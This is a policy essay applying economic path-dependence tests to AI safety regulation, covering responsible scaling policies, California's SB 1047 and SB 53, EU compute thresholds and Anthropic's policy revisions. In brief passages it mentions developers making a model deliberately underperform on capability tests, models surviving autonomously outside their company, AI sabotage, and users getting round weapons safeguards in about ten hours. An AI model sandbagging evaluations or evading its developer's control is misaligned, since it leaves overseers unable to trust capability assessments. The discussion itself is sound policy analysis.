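Rigidity that suits the parties to a bargain can still be bad for everyone else. Rufus Pollock's notes on *Bureaucracy* reproduce a passage in which Williamson discusses Moe's example of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety agency. Business groups helped to design it, and Moe says that some of the designers intended to give it structures that would not work. Williamson adds that private organisations also result from compromise, but that competition limits how inefficient they can become. Williamson, who framed the remediability criterion, here comes close to Pierson's complaint.

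A law is not excused just because its rigidity was deliberate. Even if a critic cannot show that a more flexible version would have won enough support, they may be able to show that passing nothing would have been better. Passing nothing is nearly always feasible, since a bill can fail even if no alternative has a majority.

### The four questions, reworded for a law

For a statute, the questions about the alternative, the knowledge, the cost and the chance of switching now become:

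1. What else could the legislature have done, including nothing, and who would have carried it out?
2. Could enough of the people who had to vote for the alternative have learned, at a reasonable cost, that it was better?
3. Could its supporters have won the votes at a cost below the gain, and if not, why did the others refuse?
4. Can those with the power to amend the law still do so at a net gain, counting what people have built around it?

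The test's first requirement, that the alternative be feasible, rules out comparing the existing law with a perfect law under perfect officials. If the alternative needs two hundred trained inspectors and the state has twenty, the critic has to compare the existing law with what the alternative would achieve with twenty.

The second condition is harder to satisfy than its market counterpart. An investor who knows that technology B is better can act alone, but an expert who knows that a bill is bad has to convince a majority of legislators, many of whom are hearing confident advice to the contrary from people with money at stake. A warning published before the vote doesn't show that the problem was knowable unless legislators had some way to tell it from the warnings that proved wrong.

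The word "feasible" needs the most care when an alternative lacked a majority. If we call such an alternative infeasible, every law passes the test, because legislatures don't enact bills that lack the votes. Critics found the same circular argument in the market version. If we instead call anything within the legislature's legal powers feasible, we compare real politicians with imaginary ones who never disagree, which is the mistake Coase and Williamson criticized.

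It is better to ask why the votes were missing. Some legislators may not have understood the proposal, and the time and money needed to explain it to them are costs like any others.

Others may have refused because their supporters would lose, as the families would in the company-law example. The critic then has to look for compensation that would have changed their minds. The £70 million that the small shareholders pay is not a cost to society, because the families receive it. Only the expense of arranging the deal is. If that is £15 million, the reform still gains £25 million overall and the alternative was feasible. The families' fear that a later legislature would take the money back might also be resolved, for example by paying them in full before the new rule takes effect. A critic who finds such a solution has a much stronger case than one who only adds up the gains.

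Legislators may also want something different. If a majority knowingly gives up a modest gain in safety for more privacy, it has not made an error that better information or a better-designed deal would correct. An economist might still calculate a net loss, but Williamson would accept this kind of political obstacle unless deception or unfair discrimination had prevented a majority from forming for the safer rule.

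The fourth question depends heavily on the kind of rule, because different people have to agree to change it:

| Kind of rule | Who has to agree to a change |
|---|---|
| An American agency's regulation | The agency, usually after public consultation |
| A Californian statute | A majority in both chambers, and the governor |
| A common-law precedent | A higher court, the same court if it will overrule itself, or the legislature |
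| The US Constitution | Normally two-thirds of both houses of Congress, then three-quarters of the states |
| A treaty of the European Union | Every member state |

Amending a law can be risky even when the formal requirements are easy to meet. A bill that corrects one definition gives opponents a chance to weaken other parts of the law. Supporters may therefore leave in place a defect that both sides want to fix, because they can't be sure the legislature would stop there.

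## The warnings that AI safety frameworks will be frozen, and the replies

People who fear that lawmakers will freeze a defect into AI safety rules disagree about what the defect will be. Some think lawmakers will copy companies' safety frameworks while they are still too lenient. Others think lawmakers will write detailed rules that soon become outdated as the technology changes. A group of experts that advised California's governor also warned that lawmakers might wait too long and lose the chance to act.

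### A template that asks too little

The fear of lenient rules dates from the autumn of 2023. Anthropic had just published its first safety framework, called a responsible scaling policy ("scaling" means training models with more and more computation). The British government then asked seven companies to set out their safety policies for a summit in early November. On 31 October the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, assessed the request and the companies' answers in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023).

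In a comment on that article, Akash Wasil, a policy researcher at the campaign group Control AI, wrote that regulation based on such policies would "lock-in an incorrect burden of proof". Wasil expected governments to let developers keep scaling until auditors could show clear signs of danger and prove that the safeguards were inadequate. Wasil said we expect the opposite in other high-risk industries.

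The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive. Suppose tests determine whether each of 80 models is safe but leave another 20 in doubt. Those 20 go ahead if auditors have to prove danger, but they all wait, including any harmless ones, if developers have to prove safety.

Wasil also thought that Anthropic had promised less than it seemed. Anthropic sorted its models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stronger safeguards at each level. Before scaling beyond models that reached ASL-3, the company would have to make it unlikely that criminals could steal the model, and define ASL-4. Wasil objected that Anthropic could meet the second condition by publishing a blog post with a weak definition, but became less sceptical of the security condition after seeing a prediction market that gave a 35 per cent chance that the condition would make Anthropic pause for at least a month.

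Wasil accepted that governments can more easily require what companies already do, but wanted METR, then called ARC Evals, to say publicly that developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety, and that finding no dangerous abilities was not enough. Miotti and Wasil (2023) went much further in *Taking control*, rejecting voluntary commitments as insufficient and calling for an international consortium to oversee the most advanced AI and a global cap on the computing power used to train a model.

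Simeon Campos, who had spent about ten months working on AI standards at European and international bodies, argued in the same season that existing international standards were a better starting point. ISO 31000 gives general guidance on managing risk, and ISO/IEC 23894 adapts it to AI. An organisation that follows them decides how much risk it will accept, looks systematically for what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, and reduces the risks until they are acceptable.

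Campos mainly objected that company policies did not set an acceptable level of risk. Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own outside the company, but did not say whether this meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. American nuclear regulators require a reactor design to have a calculated rate of core damage no higher than once in 10,000 years. Campos argued that without a number, nobody can tell after an accident whether the company managed the risk badly or was unlucky.

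Campos expected the weak version to become law because companies would lobby for it and policymakers would struggle to tell it from an ambitious one. He also thought governments would have little time to revise their rules before the risks became serious. He wanted companies to rename their policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to state at the top that governments should not adopt them as public policy.

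Campos's own alternative was not ready to copy into law either. He conceded that most people working on European standards considered the two ISO documents weak, and that risk experts from industries such as medical devices considered them extremely weak. The documents contained a procedure for setting risk limits, but someone would still have had to choose the limits for AI.

### Does a weak first rule help or block a stronger one?

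Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, thought they would make good regulation more likely. Christiano (2023) argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that they give governments information about existing practice, make it easier to argue that serious precautions are sometimes necessary, and build up the procedures and experience regulators will need. They also give outsiders something definite to criticise.

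Christiano did not think the voluntary policies were enough. He wrote that a competent state would already be regulating, and that a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold but still leave a lot of risk. But where he had seen people discuss voluntary policies, he thought the likely alternative was less action. He said he would have had significant reservations if he thought the policies made regulation harder.

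A reader of the article replied that the policies support regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. On this view, a company that persuades governments to enforce its own method of managing risk can keep scaling while appearing safe.

In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger (2023) described how he hoped companies' policies would become law. Companies would commit to stop when their models reach certain abilities and to resume when they meet certain safety targets. Governments would see the system working and base binding rules on it. Hubinger acknowledged that nobody yet knew what measurements could show that a model capable of seizing power was safe, so the most important targets would have to come later.

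Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic, told Campos that their disagreement was really about politics. A merely adequate law wastes the opportunity if lawmakers will act only once, but Hubinger expected new opportunities to "keep arising in rapid succession" as AI became more important to the economy. He also thought it would be hard to design a first rule that blocked later ones. Governments can change their minds, it is easier to give an existing regulator more work than to abolish it, and politicians like to pass new laws without repealing old ones.

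Hubinger's argument is a good reply to the fear of lenient rules, but it gives more reason to fear outdated ones. If governments readily add rules and seldom remove them, they will supplement weak rules with stronger ones, but misguided rules will stay in force.

Cigarette warnings show how a weak rule can block a stronger one. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recount that the first federal rule, in 1966, required one line on each packet stating that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for this line and against stronger warnings, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. The federal rule then overrode the states' efforts.

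Congress strengthened the cigarette warning in 1969 and again in 1984, but the ban on separate state warnings survived both changes. Hubinger's view that rules accumulate therefore depends on the first law leaving other lawmakers free to add more. A state law such as SB 53 leaves other states free to do so, but a federal law that set a low standard and barred states from exceeding it would prevent them from adding stricter rules.

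One person who replied to Wasil defended the policies, arguing that we can only see a little way ahead "thru the fog" and should therefore set guidelines bit by bit. This person agreed that Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 was an IOU, but hoped that an independent body would be writing such standards by the time Anthropic had to keep the promise. Holden Karnofsky, who also defended the policies, similarly argued for commitments that companies can revise as they learn.

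The same person conceded that making developers prove that scaling was safe was the safer approach and probably the right one for the time being. But they worried that a developer might need to build a larger model to gather the evidence. They also feared another kind of lock-in, in which governments that adopted the right rule for the wrong reasons might later keep to those reasons when they led to the wrong rule. Wasil answered that he was not asking anyone to wait until they could see the whole way ahead.

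Others denied that the policies put the burden in the wrong place. A good policy, they said, would oblige the company to make a high-quality safety argument before each risky step. Whether this happened would depend first on the company, and then on whether regulators insisted on good arguments.

Bommasani and colleagues report that Anthropic added stronger safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Wasil had feared that companies would wait for auditors to show that a model was dangerous, but Anthropic did not. However, this was one company's decision under a policy that it could rewrite.

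The laws passed since 2023 are consistent with both sides' predictions. Christiano expected voluntary policies to lead to regulation, and California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws on safety frameworks. Wasil and Campos expected governments to adopt the companies' approach, and California's SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow a framework of their own design. The law requires neither auditors to prove danger nor developers to prove safety, so a developer whose tests are inconclusive can go ahead if its own framework allows it.

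### Rules that the technology outgrows

By late 2024, some people who took the risks of AI seriously had begun to warn against regulating it too early. Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the German think tank KIRA, argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that safety advocates had tried to regulate abilities that did not yet exist, such as substantial help with biological attacks. These rules impose paperwork immediately, while their benefits come later and are hard to see.

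Leicht worried more about lasting opposition than about a lasting law. California's SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, failed in 2024 when Governor Newsom vetoed it, but its opponents now knew one another and knew which arguments worked. Warnings that seemed premature would also make politicians less willing to believe later ones. Leicht would have preferred to spend those years building government bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which test models and had made few enemies. He admitted that this advice was weaker if AI became dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents to alert people first.

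In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), Nicholas Caputo, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examined the danger in the wording of the laws. He noted that many of them relied on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. For several years, developers had improved their models mainly by doing more pretraining, and the computation needed was easy to measure. So lawmakers used compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which a law applies to a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶.

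Developers then found that they could also improve models by training them further on reasoning problems and letting them compute for longer before answering. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining and 3 × 10²⁴ for training on reasoning. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the model is above the European threshold if both stages count and below it if only pretraining does. If the developer then lets the model use a hundred times as much computation on each answer, the model may become much more capable, but none of this extra computation is training.

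Caputo saw a similar problem in the AI Act's use of the word "model". The choice was reasonable when officials drafted the law, but much of the risk may now come from agents and other systems built around a model. He described writing too much detail into a law as a potential "trap".

He wrote when developers were reportedly getting less from pretraining, though he acknowledged that people in the field disagreed about this. He thought the existing laws would probably keep working if pretraining continued to drive progress.

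That uncertainty makes it hard to base a law on a technical forecast. A legislature that had abandoned pretraining as a measure in early 2025 would have taken a side in an unsettled dispute. Caputo instead suggested counting all the computation that goes into a model, asking cloud companies to report unusually heavy use, requiring developers to be more open and giving regulators more expertise.

Leicht made the broader case in *A Moving Target*, published in July 2025, the day after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. He had opposed the moratorium, but thought its opponents had no clear idea of what comprehensive regulation should contain. European lawmakers first aimed the AI Act at particular uses of AI, then added rules on general-purpose models, and then needed a code of practice to adjust to models that reason at length. Leicht warned that getting comprehensive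 rules wrong could "calcify misguided barriers" and use up political goodwill.

He also doubted that lawmakers could foresee a change. They can learn little from the location of computer chips, because the same chips can serve many purposes. Effects on jobs or economic growth are a better guide, but they may appear only after a sudden improvement has made the technology dangerous.

Lawmakers could try to avoid the problem with a conditional law, which takes effect when AI reaches a stated level of ability. Capability thresholds work this way. Leicht thought such a condition would be either too vague for companies to know when it applied or so specific that they could train their models to stay below it. A developer might even deliberately make a model do badly on the test. Politicians would also get little credit for a law that did nothing when they passed it.

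This left rules that don't depend on how developers build their models, such as whistleblower protection, reporting duties and outside testing. Leicht supported these rules, which are close to what SB 53 requires, but he did not think they matched the scale of the problem. He rejected inaction and asked advocates to rethink their approach from the start.

Caputo gave the best reply to the fear of rigid rules while making his own argument. A rule has to be specific to mean anything, and the AI Act already includes ways of updating itself, including a duty on the European Commission to revise the criteria for which models it covers. Thresholds in a law therefore need not be frozen. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, although agencies took longer to withdraw some of the rules it had set in motion. But a president can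 revoke an order with a signature, so this is weak evidence of how long a statute would last.

### Waiting until the chance has gone

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy argues that early choices about technology and policy create lasting path dependence, and its main example is internet security. Bommasani and Singer wrote the report, published in June 2025, with a working group that Newsom had asked for advice.

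The internet began as a US Department of Defense project for a small community of users who trusted one another. Bommasani and colleagues argue that its early protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, suited that community but left weaknesses that persisted as the network grew. People already knew by 1976 that computer security was poor. An article that year in *ACM Computing Surveys* counted 339 computer-related crimes, with an average loss of $544,000, and blamed the complexity and disorganisation of most operating systems.

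In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. He wanted to count the computers on the internet, but he lost control of the program, and within a day it had compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of them. Morris became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The authors think that the government dealt with the incident but not the underlying weaknesses. When the network opened to commercial use, many more companies and users had a stake in how it worked. By 2002, they conclude, the flaws "had effectively become locked in".

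The history supports only part of this conclusion. The 1976 article was about operating systems, so it shows that experts knew computers were insecure, but not that anyone had a secure design for the network. Morris's program got in through bugs in mail and user-lookup software, and through weak passwords and trust between machines. Administrators could repair the bugs one machine at a time. The case for lock-in is stronger for the protocols, since computers have to share them, just as connecting railways have to share a gauge.

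The authors' estimates of the cost are also hard to use. They write that the missed opportunity costs the United States millions of dollars a year, but also that consumers lose between 0.9 and 4.1 per cent of GDP, which would be $260 billion to $1.2 trillion at the 2024 GDP of about $29 trillion. Neither estimate separates out the loss that a safer early design would have prevented.

Bommasani and colleagues accept that AI differs from the early internet, because developers can test a model in isolation and have more control over its release. They quote an international scientific report on AI safety which describes an "evidence dilemma": measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. They recommend acting early in ways that produce evidence, through more openness from developers, outside assessment, protection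 for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm. They want officials to be able to change both the number in any threshold and what it measures.

Bommasani and colleagues use path dependence as a reason to regulate now, while Leicht uses a similar idea as a reason to postpone comprehensive rules. They are closer in practice than this suggests, because both support openness and outside testing. They disagree most about how soon to expect another chance to regulate. Bommasani and colleagues warn that the present chance may not last, but Leicht thinks, as Hubinger did in 2023, that support for regulation can return quickly.

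### One bill, opposite amendments

People who warn about lenient rules and people who warn about rigid ones want opposite changes to the same law. Suppose a state bill would require developers to test for dangerous abilities and to stop training if a model crossed a threshold written into the statute. Wasil would want to strengthen the bill so that developers could not continue until they had shown that the model was safe. Campos would want it to state how much risk was acceptable. Leicht would probably remove the threshold and keep the duty to disclose test results. Weakening the bill to avoid locking in rigid rules would make it more likely that lenient ones were locked in.

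The warnings also involve different claims about what lawmakers know. Wasil and Campos assert third-degree path dependence. They say a better rule, which puts the burden of proof on developers, is already familiar from other industries, so a government that copies company policies instead is making an avoidable error.

Leicht says that nobody knows which comprehensive rules will suit future AI, so choosing the wrong ones would be a second-degree error. But lawmakers can know in advance that they are guessing, and they could pass simpler measures instead. Leicht is therefore accusing them of a third-degree error in deciding to write comprehensive rules at all.

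Caputo's example of the word "model" starts as second-degree path dependence, since he thinks the wording was reasonable when officials chose it. It would become third-degree if officials learned that the wording no longer worked, could amend it at a net gain, and did nothing.

Bommasani and colleagues treat poor internet security as an error that people could have avoided in the 1970s or 1980s but can no longer fully fix. For AI, they warn of a third-degree error that lawmakers have not yet made. They argue that inaction would be very harmful if the most extreme risks are real, without claiming to know that they are.

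The replies from 2023 dispute different parts of these claims of avoidable error, so evidence against one reply would not refute the others. Hubinger mostly denies that the first rules will be locked in, because he expects governments to keep adding to them. Christiano says critics are not comparing the policies with a realistic alternative, since he thought companies and governments would probably do less without them. The person who wrote of fog says nobody can yet know enough to settle the later rules.

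## Do the warnings pass the test?

Since the critics' warnings in 2023, California's governor has vetoed a strict AI bill and signed a milder one. The European Union and California have put compute thresholds into law. Anthropic has rebuilt the policy that the critics feared governments would copy. We now have enough evidence about particular cases to ask what the alternative was, who could have known it was better, whether it was feasible, and whether people can still switch.

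### Making developers prove that a model is safe

In 2023 Wasil wanted developers to show that a model was safe before scaling further, so the alternative to the companies' approach was already public. Nobody could show at the time that it would work better. Whether it would depends on how many models with inconclusive test results are dangerous, and on how much is lost by holding back the safe ones.

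Suppose again that tests leave 20 models in doubt. Holding one back costs $2 billion, so holding back all 20 costs $40 billion. A dangerous model does $100 billion of damage if its developer releases it. If one doubtful model in 20 is dangerous, the delay prevents $100 billion of damage and is well worth its cost. If only one in 100 is, the delay prevents $20 billion of damage on average, which is half its cost. The break-even rate is one in 50, and in 2023 nobody knew whether the true rate was above or below that.

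Anthropic's experience has since provided some evidence. From October 2024 the company required itself to make an affirmative case that each model was well short of its capability thresholds, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In May 2025 it could no longer make that case for biological weapons, so it switched on stronger safeguards. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that more than nine months later, and after a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. Part of the difficulty, Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced the rewritten policy, is that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

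If tests can stay inconclusive for most of a year, the side that has to prove its case will often fail, so the choice of rule matters as much as Wasil thought. But Wasil's rule could also hold back harmless models for a long time without anybody learning that they were harmless. In the biological case, Anthropic added the safeguards and released the model without a long delay, and it described the burden as reasonable. Karnofsky expects later thresholds to be much harder. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect a model from state-backed thieves that soon without a pause, possibly of years, or a slowdown with a similar effect.

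By 2026 Anthropic was recommending something close to Wasil's rule, though for the whole industry and not as a promise of its own. Version 3.4 recommends that a developer whose models reach a threshold "should make a strong argument" that they will not make a catastrophe more likely, and that third parties judge whether the argument is good enough. Karnofsky compares this to how the US Food and Drug Administration treats new medicines. In June, Anthropic (2026) also proposed a law under which developers would test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, and answer to an agency with the power to act on the results. A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals has a commercial interest in rules that bind everybody, so Anthropic's support doesn't prove that the rule is better, but it does show that at least one leading developer thinks the industry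 could operate under it.

### What the veto of SB 1047 shows

The best evidence on feasibility is the fate of SB 1047, which both houses of California's Legislature passed in August 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That is weaker than Wasil's rule, because the Attorney General would still have had to show in court that the risk was unreasonable. An earlier draft came closer to Wasil's rule by exempting developers from most duties if they could give reasonable assurance that a model lacked hazardous abilities. The Assembly's analysis of the bill lists the removal of this exemption among the committee's proposed amendments.

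Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, but his veto message does not quite show that no strict rule was feasible. As quoted in the California Assembly analysis of SB 53, he agreed that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable" but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". That objection concerns the evidence behind the bill, and the quoted parts of the message do not address who should carry the burden of proof.

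A politician's stated reason may not be the real one, so what Newsom signed is also relevant. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which contains no ban on releasing risky models. According to another California Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. By then Newsom had the California report he had asked for, and he still signed only a disclosure law, though the Legislature hadn't sent him a stricter one.

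Karnofsky's explanation is that, in the current political climate, regulators find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet, because officials care a great deal about not slowing the industry down. He has a stake in the matter, since he helped design the policies and then joined the company that first adopted one. But the enacted text of SB 53 supports his explanation. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) state that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" the writing and publishing of safety frameworks as best practice, and the law then requires this practice.

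If Karnofsky is right, legislators in 2023 or 2024 could not have copied a rule that developers prove safety, because no company was following one. This supports Christiano's view that the realistic alternative to weak policies was less regulation rather than better regulation. It also supports the critics, because companies' choices in 2023 would have limited what legislatures could require afterwards. In that case, it was mostly the companies that could have avoided the error.

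Switching is still possible. SB 53 stops cities and counties from making their own rules on how large developers manage catastrophic risk, but it does not stop the Legislature from making stricter ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed federal legislation that would include compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators inside the companies.

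On this evidence, the legislators who passed over a stricter burden of proof between 2023 and 2025 did not make an avoidable error. They knew of the alternative, but nobody could show that it was better, and Newsom vetoed a milder version. This conclusion would change if there were proof that he would have signed a bill requiring developers to argue that their models were safe, provided it was based on the study he wanted. In that case, the bill's supporters could have had a stronger law by waiting a year.

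### The choice of a compute threshold

Europe's negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023. They had several alternatives. President Biden's order had used 10²⁶ a few weeks earlier, and Anthropic had published capability thresholds in September. An annex to the AI Act lists other measures, including the size of a model's training data, its benchmark results and the number of businesses that use it. The threshold is only a presumption, because the European Commission may use these measures to include a model below it, and a developer above it may argue that its model should be excluded.

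California's threshold is a firm boundary. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Caputo had published his warning about laws that count only pretraining by the time Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the drafters avoided that problem by including "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" in the count. An introductory recital to the EU's AI Act already counted the computation spent on all methods of improving a model before release. Neither law counts the computation that a model uses to answer questions, so that gap remains.

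A capability threshold, which would cover only models with dangerous abilities, would come closer to what legislators care about. But a developer would have to test its model to learn whether the law required testing. Before officials propose a new definition, SB 53 requires them to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the rule is simple, and whether outsiders can check if a model is covered. A training computation threshold does well on all three criteria, while a capability threshold does badly.

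Anthropic has found it hard to apply its threshold for models that can automate AI research or greatly speed it up. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said on its policy updates page that ruling out that its newest model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold took judgments "more subjective than we would like". It replaced the threshold later that month, clarified the new one in April and revised it in July, when it conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) then examined the company's models of mid-July, with access to non-public data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

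Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that in a document dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, Anthropic told American financial regulators that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's research as a whole. But if a statute applied only above such a threshold, a developer's lawyers would have ample room to dispute whether it applied.

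Anthropic's legislative proposal covers models by capability, the measure the company prefers, but it also adds cruder thresholds based on revenue and spending to include very large developers.

### Who can change the threshold

A number that will go out of date does little harm if somebody can change it quickly. The AI Act, SB 1047 and SB 53 dealt with this differently:

| Law | Who can change the definition | What a change requires |
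|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 | The European Commission | A "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects, normally within three months |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | California's Government Operations Agency | A regulation, approved by a new Board of Frontier Models |
| SB 53, enacted in 2025 | The California Legislature and the governor | A new statute |

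Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the figure "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". California's SB 1047 would have required the agency to "issue regulations" updating the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. SB 53 sets the same schedule, but requires the Department of Technology to "make recommendations about whether and how to update" the definitions and send them to the Legislature.

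Each correction takes at least a year longer than it would have under SB 1047. Suppose the Department reports on 1 January 2027 that the threshold misses an important kind of model. The Legislature can pass a bill during 2027, and an ordinary bill would take effect on 1 January 2028. Under SB 1047, the new definition would have been due on the day of the report. The Legislature may also do nothing, whereas SB 1047 would have legally required the agency to act.

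California's legislators knew that SB 53 might need updating. They wrote into it that the frontier of AI was "rapidly evolving" and that models from smaller companies might one day pose a catastrophic risk, in which case "additional legislation may be needed". They also knew of the alternative, because the same Legislature had voted for it a year earlier. Biden's order had required the Commerce Department to keep its threshold up to date, and Europe's law had been in force for more than a year.

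The delegated power also looks feasible. Newsom wrote in his veto message that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", which is an argument for such a power. SB 53 delegates a different decision by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept, by regulation, federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's own.

Letting an agency update the threshold also has drawbacks. An agency needs technical staff to set a threshold well, and companies may find it easier to lobby an agency than a legislature. An agency could also raise the threshold and exempt some developers. If the definition may change every year, developers will find it harder to know in advance whether the law will cover a model they are planning. SB 53 requires officials to consider this, among other things.

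The numbers pass the test, since nobody has produced a measure that is clearly better and as easy to apply. Europe's way of changing its number also passes. California's failure to let an agency update the definition is probably a third-degree error, though it has done little harm so far. Nobody has pointed to a dangerous model that fell outside the law because of it, and the first recommendations are not due until January. This judgment would change if records of the 2025 negotiations showed that SB 53 would have lost its majority or Newsom's signature by delegating this power.

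### Anthropic's regret about its first policy

Anthropic wrote its first policy without needing anybody's vote, so feasibility is easier to judge here than in any legislature. The company adopted the policy in September 2023 and replaced most of it on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, compare the two versions:

| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
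|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | An implied promise to pause training and release | No such promise |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Rising AI Safety Levels, as the company's own commitment | Recommendations to the whole industry |
| Security against theft by states | The company's own commitment at higher levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Models that could automate a junior researcher's work | A written case that the company had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No threshold at this level |
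| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Sabotage by AI models | No separate category | A separate category |
| Public goals | Not required | A Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the company grades itself against |
| Public assessment of overall risk | Not required | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a serious effort to match a competitor's better ones where it could do so at similar cost. Its old promise to pause had never been absolute, because a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same abilities without equivalent ones.

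Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because its tests rarely showed clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done less than it hoped, and it could not meet the highest security requirements alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Karnofsky had thought of the first policy as a draft that the company would keep improving, and did not expect outsiders to treat it as a set of unbreakable promises. He writes that many people see any loosening of the policy as dishonourable. If he had seen later changes that way, he would have pushed for a "very different (and far less ambitious) initial design". He began arguing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year.

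Keeping the old design had a drawback that year. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down, which Karnofsky thinks would have done little to benefit the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgments as a result, but a safety policy that rewards people for finding their models harmless has a serious flaw.

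Karnofsky did not foresee that revision would be so hard, and it is difficult to see how he could have, since no company had published such a policy before. That part of the error is second-degree. The security targets are different because Karnofsky already believed in 2023 that a company could not protect its models from state-backed thieves if powerful AI arrived soon. He supported that target anyway because he thought it useful to start by agreeing that such security was desirable, and he assumed that companies would object to anything they could not do.

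Others objected at the time. In the first long comment under Karnofsky's article, a critic recalls repeatedly telling Anthropic employees that the security commitments were unachievable. The critic says the employees dismissed the point and described the policy as binding. This is one side's memory of private conversations, though the critic also links to a written exchange. Together with Karnofsky's admission, it is good evidence that the information was available to anyone at the company who wanted it.

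It's less clear that a modest first policy would have been better. Karnofsky believes the ambitious one made Anthropic much better at stopping users from tricking its models into helping with weapons, because staff in many departments knew the company had publicly promised to do so. He is unsure whether this was worth the effort, and the critic thinks a determined user can still get round the safeguards in about ten hours. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's, and they might have paid less attention to a list of achievable goals. Anthropic could perhaps have had the advantages of both approaches by keeping its detailed near-term safeguards, the part Karnofsky counts as a partial success, and promising nothing about security against states.

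Anthropic did get out of its commitment, but the critic calls the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first. They came to view the new policy more favourably, but they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own. Further changes have been much easier. The company issued four more versions between April and July, and the latest, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. These versions changed the threshold for automated research twice and the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons once.

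Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's previous policy would have required a pause or slowdown once the company declared that AI was dramatically speeding up its research. Anthropic told financial regulators roughly that on 10 November, but the new policy did not require a pause or slowdown. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Dropping the requirement did not stop the company from pausing, but the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and this one covers release, not development.

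Anthropic's first policy was therefore partly a second-degree error and partly an avoidable one, which the company has since corrected. We could call the whole design an avoidable error only if we knew that modest targets would have produced the same safeguards. If they would not have, the design that Karnofsky regrets may have been the best one available in 2023.

### Did SB 53 freeze the older policy?

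Wasil and Campos feared that governments would copy the companies' policies into law, and SB 53 became law five months before Anthropic abandoned much of its own policy. But California had copied very little of what Anthropic dropped. SB 53 contains no AI Safety Levels and no duty to pause. It requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to spot dangerous abilities. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy still has thresholds, though most no longer commit the company to the safeguards it thinks the industry needs. A developer can loosen its policy this far and still comply with SB 53.

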